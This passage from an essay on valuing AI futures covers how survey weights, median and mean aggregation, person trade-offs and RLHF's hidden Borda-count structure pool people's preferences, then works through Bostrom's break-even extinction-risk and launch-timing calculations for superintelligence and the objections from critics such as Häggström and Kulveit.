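The median has its own faults. In the study that Devlin and colleagues use, full health and three states with one slight problem all had a median of 1, so curing slight pain would gain no QALYs. Medians can also reverse a majority's ranking. In Schneider's example, one person values two health states at 0.65 and 0.44, a second values them at 0.94 and 0.83, and a third at 0.34 and 0.98. Two of the three people prefer the first state, but its median is 0.65, lower than the second state's 0.83.

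Schneider suggests skipping the public scale. Analysts would score each policy using each person's own weights and count how many people it suits, as in the last column of the table. The cautious policy wins four votes to one. Schneider acknowledges that, under this method, a tiny benefit to a small majority can outweigh any loss to a large minority.

Devlin and colleagues find no clear ethical reason for health economists to use the mean. They recommend publishing several value sets and letting decision-makers choose. A study of AI futures should do the same, and also report the votes for each policy. If the results conflict, the government has to choose between counting people and adding up how much they care, and it should say which it chose.

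### Are full health and death equally far apart for everyone?

Adding up how much people care requires a common unit. But a standard gamble shows only where a state falls between death and full health for one person, so someone who cares a great deal about staying alive and someone who hardly cares can give that state the same weight. Averaging the weights treats the difference between death and full health as equally large for everyone.

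This assumption has a good moral defence. It means a year in full health counts as one QALY whoever lives it, so nobody's life counts for more because they love it more or complain more loudly. Most people would want a public health service to work that way.

But a simple average treats the difference between extinction and the self-governed future as equally important to everyone. This is a rule for treating people equally, and researchers haven't found that the difference does matter equally to everyone. In an invented example, two people give the caretaker future weights of 0.90 and 0.50, which average 0.70. If the difference matters three times as much to the second person, the average should be (0.90 + 3 × 0.50)/4 = 0.60. If it matters three times as much to the first, the average should be 0.80, and no gamble could show which figure is right.

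The economist Kenneth Arrow thought comparisons of how well off different people are had no meaning. He proved in his impossibility theorem that no method of combining rankings alone can meet a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen concluded that social decisions need information beyond rankings, which could include such comparisons. Sen's view seems more useful here, since a government can't avoid weighing one person's loss against another's, but it would still need a basis for the comparison.

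John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the usual argument for adding up utilities, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain its role in AI research. Suppose that every person and the AI system follow expected utility theory, that people agree on the probabilities, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then its score for an outcome must be a weighted sum:

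U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights *w*. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that someone who didn't know which person they would become should assume an equal chance of being each one. But equal weights are meaningful only if different people's utilities are on the same scale.

### When people disagree about the best future

Full health is a natural top for a health scale because nearly everyone agrees it is the best health state, but there is no similar agreement on the best AI future.

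Jakubczyk uses a family with 18 days of holiday to show how averaging can favour one person. The daughter wants 12 days at the seaside and 6 in the mountains, and the son wants the reverse. The daughter therefore wants 50% as much time in the mountains as at the seaside, and the son wants 200%. The parents take the average, 125%, and book 8 days at the seaside and 10 in the mountains. The children's preferences are equal and opposite, but the result favours the son because the parents averaged mountain time as a percentage of seaside time.

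Which of the two AI futures appears better can also depend on which one researchers fix at 1. Suppose half the public values the self-governed future at 1 and the caretaker future at 0.8, the other half reverses these values, and everyone values extinction at 0. If researchers fix the self-governed future at 1, the second group's value for the caretaker future becomes 1/0.8 = 1.25. The caretaker future then averages 1.025 and appears better. If they fix the caretaker future at 1 instead, the self-governed future averages 1.025 and appears better.

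Setting each person's own favourite at 1 restores the tie, at 0.9 each, but it replaces one stipulation with another, that everyone's favourite is better than extinction by the same amount. The result also depends on which futures are in the survey. Suppose researchers add a third future that the second group likes twice as much as the caretaker future and the first group dislikes. The second group's weights for the original two futures fall by half, to 0.5 and 0.4. The self-governed future now beats the caretaker future by 0.70 to 0.65, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

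Researchers should fix the list of futures before the interviews and calculate the averages with each plausible anchor. If the top-ranked future changes with the anchor, the survey hasn't shown which future the public prefers.

### Asking about other people

The person trade-off asks for the comparison between people directly. One form resembles the question that tied disability weights to death. One programme saves 100 people, who then live in full health, and another cures *N* people of an illness. When the two seem equally good,

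100 × 1 = *N* × (1 − weight), which gives weight = 1 − 100/*N*.

If *N* is 500, the illness has a weight of 0.80. A National Academies paper credits the approach to Erik Nord and describes it as a way to find how many outcomes of one kind have the same social value as another.

If people cared only about total health, their choices between health programmes would match their standard gamble answers, but often we shouldn't expect them to. Someone might accept up to a 0.1% risk of death to cure a limp, which implies that curing 1,000 limps is as good as saving one life. The same person might well choose to save the life over curing the 1,000 limps, because they may be willing to risk their own life for their own benefit but not to let someone else die so that others can walk better.

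OHE describes a similar conflict in the UK. The new value set, based on questions about people's own health, is likely to favour treatments that lengthen life over those that improve it. But when researchers ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many respondents put quality of life before length. Personal answers about states worse than death are especially risky to reuse. *The QALY is ableist* argues that the public's preferences about such states are ill-informed, misconstrued or irrelevant to social decisions.

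Each type of question is useful, not just social questions, even though an AI future is imposed on everyone.

| What a government wants to know | Suitable question |
|---|---|
| How good a future is for the people living in it | Gamble or time trade-off with the respondent's own life |
| How to weigh a gain for some people against a loss for others | Person trade-off |
| What risk of extinction people would accept on everyone's behalf | Collective gamble |

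In a person trade-off, respondents could imagine two countries, each run like one of the futures. If they judge that letting 1,000 people move from the caretaker country to the self-governed one is as good as saving 100 lives, the caretaker future has a weight of 0.90 on a scale where one person's death is 0.

Analysts shouldn't add up the social answers as though they were personal ones. Suppose one person in 100 would suffer badly in a future and the other 99 would live well, but all 100 rate it lower out of concern for the victim. Adding up their social answers would count the same suffering 100 times, while adding up their personal answers would count it once.

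### The voting rule inside RLHF

AI developers also pool people's answers in RLHF, usually without saying how they weigh one person against another. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) say that this largely avoids the question of how to reconcile people who disagree, and cite evidence that it can give minorities too little weight.

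Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that pooling raters' comparisons into one reward model amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every other option a voter ranks below it. In an invented example, 100 raters compare three replies to a political question. Sixty rank a direct answer first, a balanced summary second and a refusal last. The other forty rank the summary first, the refusal second and the direct answer last. If every pair comes up equally often, the summary wins 70% of its comparisons, the direct answer 60% and the refusal 20%. The reward model will therefore score the summary highest, although 60 raters prefer the direct answer. Without the refusal, which no rater ranks first, the direct answer would win, and the company probably didn't intend the refusal to have that effect.

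Wojtowicz and colleagues propose estimating each person's or group's preferences separately, then combining them by a rule the developer states openly. One such rule picks the model with the highest total welfare among those that don't harm any person or group beyond a set limit. In the table of five respondents, if nobody may lose more than 0.10 compared with their preferred policy, the cautious policy is excluded because E would lose 0.16. Another rule, random dictatorship, follows the wishes of one participant drawn by lot. It gives nobody a reason to lie, but few people would want a permanent future chosen that way.

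The researchers tested their rules on people's preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot replies and trolley problems. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features, and they take the weights given to different people as an input. This is an improvement because it makes the comparison between people explicit, but it doesn't measure that comparison either.

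### Doubts about preferences

Some AI researchers think the problem begins before answers are combined, with the use of preferences at all. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference mixes what a person values with addiction, fashion and social pressure. Someone may put work before family out of ambition or because they feel they have no choice, and their preference looks the same either way. A ranking also leaves out reasons. If one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste, although each side has arguments that the other could answer. The paper calls for "thick models of value", which would record what people care about and why.

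Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards that the affected people negotiate for each role, such as the rules of the road for self-driving cars. They doubt that any developer would have the incentive to build a system that serves everyone's preferences impartially, and fear that power would become concentrated if one tried. In health economics, *Preferences as fairness judgments* (2024) similarly treats social value as a matter of agreement rather than aggregation. It notes that German judges hearing a challenge to a public insurer's funding decision would ask whether the insurer had followed legitimate principles and procedures, and would be unlikely to ask whether it had maximised anyone's satisfaction.

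Defenders of preferences can reply that these objections apply to crude preferences. Researchers can correct for known biases, leave out choices made under conditions such as addiction, or ask people which preferences they want to have. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a preference-based rule can also include limits on harm. Such a rule may even include rights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over AI systems that copy their work, and accept that one could defend the veto as a policy everyone would prefer on reflection.

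Edelman and colleagues answer that these repairs require outside judgments about what counts as a bias or as full information, which can't be derived from a list of preferences. That is correct, but thick models also require someone to judge what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

The objections are strongest against making a survey's weights the goal of a powerful AI system, because the system would pursue the numbers without the reasons behind them. They are weaker against using the weights as evidence in a public decision, because people negotiating a standard still need to know how much each side would give up, and interviewers can ask for reasons along with the numbers. The National Academies paper likewise argues that such measures in health care should inform fair deliberation, not replace it.

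### People who can't answer

Valuation studies usually interview only adults, just as most elections allow only adults to vote. Excluding children is a serious omission when people are valuing a permanent future, since today's children would live in it longest. OHE is working on a UK value set for the child version of EQ-5D, and its earlier research examined whether adults and adolescents have different preferences. *Valuing child and adolescent health* notes that the values depend on whose preferences researchers use and whose point of view respondents take. Teenagers could at least compare AI futures in pairwise choices that don't mention anyone's death, and researchers could report their answers separately.

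Nobody can interview future people, but living adults can answer on their behalf. In 1996 a US expert panel, quoted in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, defended the use of community values by imagining a public "blind to its own self-interest". An AI survey could ask respondents to choose without knowing which generation they will belong to. But giving each future person the same weight as a living one would let guesswork decide the result, because even the number of future people depends on which AI future is chosen. If 8 billion living people give the caretaker future a weight of 0.90, and researchers guess that 80 billion future people would give it 0.60, the average is 0.63. It would be better to publish the 0.90 and the 0.60 side by side.

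People in other countries could answer, but no government has to ask them. Schneider argues that a value set should count only members of the society for which a decision is made. That justifies a national sample for a national health service, but a worldwide sample for extinction, which would affect everyone. In an invented example, people in a country with 4% of the world's population give the caretaker future a weight of 0.80, and everyone else gives it 0.95. The fast policy scores higher with the national figure, while the cautious policy scores higher with the world average of 0.94.

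## Calculating an acceptable AI risk from life years

A government that had a public weight for an AI future would still have to combine it with forecasts, such as how likely that future is and how long people would live in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) shows what such a calculation might look like. Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would gain QALYs for people now alive. He didn't survey anyone, although one of his numbers comes from earlier health studies.

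Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to surgery for advanced heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In effect, this is a standard gamble in which today's world is the certain option and the gamble leads to either a much longer life or extinction.

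### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, the launch kills everyone at once with probability *p* and otherwise lengthens everyone's life. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × life expectancy afterwards > life expectancy now.

Bostrom puts life expectancy now at 40 more years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For life afterwards, the paper assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. That gives 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. So

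(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, which gives *p* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, which Bostrom later said was "picked somewhat arbitrarily". If people lived only 60 more years after a launch, the break-even risk would be 33%.

### Quality, discounting and very long lives

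To allow for better or worse lives, the model multiplies each life expectancy by a quality weight. Only the ratio of the two weights matters:

*p* < 1 − (weight now × years now) / (weight afterwards × years afterwards)

If life after the launch is twice as good as life today, the break-even risk rises only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the extra years already make up most of the total.

Discounting future years lowers the break-even risk. With a constant yearly risk of death *m* and a discount rate *ρ*, a remaining life is worth 1/(*m* + *ρ*) discounted years. At the paper's middle rate of 3%, today's 40 years are worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2, and the 1,400 years are worth 32.6. If those 1,400 years are twice as good, they are worth 65.1, so the break-even risk is 1 − 18.2/65.1, or 72%. The exact length of the long life hardly matters at this rate, because even an endless life would be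 worth only 33.3 discounted years before the adjustment for quality.

People may also care less about each extra year the more years they already have. Bostrom models this by raising total discounted QALYs to the power 0.74, a typical value from health economists' studies of how people value length of life. The break-even risk becomes 1 − (18.2/65.1)^0.74, or 61%.

| Assumptions, added one at a time | Break-even risk of extinction |
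|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | 99% |
| People discount later years at 3% | 72% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 61% |

Bostrom remarks that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. With a power of 0.74, the model also predicts that people would refuse. But without discounting, it predicts that they would accept if the risk of death were just under 40%. With 3% discounting and fixed lives of 40 and 80 years, the limit is about 18%. Both figures seem high for someone in good health, and researchers could easily check them with a standard gamble about respondents' own lives.

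### Waiting until it is safer

Besides launching AI now or never, people can delay the launch. In Bostrom's timing models, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 55%, and each person has only about a 2.5% chance of dying that year, so waiting is worthwhile. Later years bring smaller gains. In the model without discounting or quality weights, waiting stops being worthwhile after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. With the adjustments for quality, discounting and diminishing value, the best delay is 8.4 years. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is 1.1 years, and if it starts at 5%, the best delay is zero.

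The paper also considers a burst of safety progress once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to about 10%. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely. The case for it depends on the burst of progress, which is a guess because the research hasn't been done yet.

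### Which numbers the public could supply

| Input | Values in the paper | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy without superintelligence | 40 years | Forecasters |
| Life expectancy after a successful launch | 60 or 1,400 years | Forecasters |
| Risk of extinction at launch | 1% to 99% | Forecasters |
| Yearly safety progress | 0% to 99% | Forecasters |
| Quality of life afterwards, relative to today | 1, 2 or 10 times | The public, once forecasters have described the future |
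| Discount rate | 0% to 5% | The public or policymakers |
| Value of very long lives | Power of 0.65 to 0.85 | The public |
| Value of future generations | Left out | The public |

The quality ratio is the parameter that most needs a survey. A ratio of 2, which the paper's tables label a "small quality difference", means that ten years of life after the launch are as good as twenty years of life today. Curing disease alone is unlikely to achieve that. Bostrom cites a 1998 time trade-off study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. He uses it to argue that old people still value staying alive, but it also implies that these patients gave their current health a weight of at least 11/12, or about 0.92, so perfect health would improve their lives by less than a tenth. (Some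 of them may simply have refused to trade time.) Most of the improvement needed for a ratio of 2 would have to come from wealth, freedom or experiences that nobody has yet had.

The ratio could also be below 1. The earlier respondent who found 10 years in the caretaker future as good as 7 years in today's world has a ratio of 0.7. The table uses the paper's formulas to recalculate the choice between launching now and never.

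| Quality afterwards, relative to today | Break-even risk: 1,400 years, no discounting | Break-even risk: 60 years, no discounting | Break-even risk: 1,400 years, with discounting and diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.7% | 93% | 88% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 67% | 61% |
| 1 | 97.1% | 33% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 95.9% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 94.3% | Never launch | Never launch |

Quality of life after launch has little effect on the acceptable risk if future years are not discounted, but at a 3% discount rate it can determine whether launching is worthwhile. At that rate, lowering the ratio of quality of life after launch to quality before it from 2 to 0.7 reduces the break-even risk from 61% to 15%. At a ratio of 0.5, launching is a mistake even if it is perfectly safe.

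The best launch date changes too. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, with 3% discounting but no diminishing value. If life after launch is twice as good as today, in the model it is best to launch immediately. If it is 0.7 times as good, it is best to wait about ten years, until the risk is 7%.

The model requires positive weights, so it excludes outcomes worse than death. These would matter even more, because a longer life would mean more years spent in them. Suppose a launch can't cause extinction but might lead to a permanent dictatorship, and people give life there a weight of −9, with their own death at 0. If they live 1,400 years with or without the dictatorship and don't discount, launching lowers their expected QALYs once the chance of dictatorship is above 9.7%, compared with 97% for extinction in the earlier calculation.

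An average would also hide conflicts between people. With 3% discounting and no change in quality of life, the break-even risk is 87% for someone who expects to live 5 more years and 34% for someone who expects to live 60. Bostrom notes that old, ill and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

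### People who don't exist yet

The model counts extinction only as the deaths of everyone now alive. Several commenters on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought this made it unsuitable as a guide to policy. One compared it to advising somebody who wants to avoid death and doesn't mind killing others.

Bostrom replied that the paper examines one part of ethics at a time and that he wouldn't endorse its focus on existing people all things considered. In a fuller view, that focus might be one consideration among several. Bostrom's 2003 paper instead counted all possible future people and found that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

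Even modest concern for future people can justify a much longer delay before launch. Another commenter reran the simplest timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. The one-tenth figure is invented, but researchers could survey people on how much they would give up.

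A reader also pointed out that the model gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people, because the average person has a 3% chance of living 1,400 years in both cases. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live longer. Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable, and that people may care about inequality between those who die and those who survive. That is fair, but it means a government would need to know people's views on risk and inequality before it could use the break-even risk.

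### Children, humanity and consent

Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that ordinary people want things a QALY calculation leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out. Grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents. AI could also explain the world better than anyone can now. The wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk.

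The point about relatives isn't convincing because it assumes that people want as many extra years as possible for everyone they love. Many parents mainly want their children to reach a normal old age, which most children will do anyway, so for them a launch offers little benefit at great risk. Bostrom accepts that the best date would be much later if years beyond about 70 had little value, but he rejects that view for a world in which old people are healthy. Also, no opposing wish cancels out the wish for humanity to survive.

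The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. Kulveit made a similar point about the surgery comparison, in which a planner seems to decide when to operate on the patient. Bostrom answered that an analysis can inform a choice whoever makes it, and that he expects the real decision to come from a process that is far from ideal anyway. An analysis can be useful in that way, but the surgery comparison still leaves out the patient's consent.

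Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept the calculation. If asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would take in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, the average person would probably not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, Häggström writes, but would find the question absurd. A defender could reply that people are confused about what they want and that the model describes their true preferences, but Häggström calls this reply paternalistic.

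Häggström's prediction is a guess, but researchers could test it. They could describe a future in full and ask people whether they would accept a 0.1%, 1% or 10% risk that everyone dies in exchange for a 1,000-year life in that future. If most people refused even the 0.1% risk because they saw little value in the extra years, the model's inputs would have to change. If they refused because they wouldn't gamble with other people's lives, they would be objecting to using the model at all.

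Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving research underground or becoming permanent. Häggström worries that policymakers will take the conclusions literally anyway.

### Assuming a utility function instead

Economists have also analysed this decision in terms of wealth. In a 2024 model by Charles Jones, which Bostrom summarises, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a yearly risk of extinction. The choice depends strongly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The planner tolerates much more risk if AI also lengthens lives.

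*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, calculates that people should pay heavily to remove a risk of extinction. It also examines how much of that risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. If no amount of spending can remove the risk, a planner with what Growiec and Prettner consider a realistic aversion to risk may prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work. This result can be reversed only if utility has no upper limit, so that enough wealth could make up for any risk short of certain extinction.

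An upper limit on utility also limits the risk of extinction worth accepting. Suppose utility is 0 at extinction and can never rise above 1, and life today is at 0.8. Unlimited wealth could then add at most 0.2, so the planner should refuse any risk of extinction above 20%. If life today were at 0.3, the planner should refuse any risk above 70%. *The Economics of p(doom)* settles such questions by choosing a utility function, but researchers could use a standard gamble to ask people directly where life today lies between extinction and a future of great wealth.
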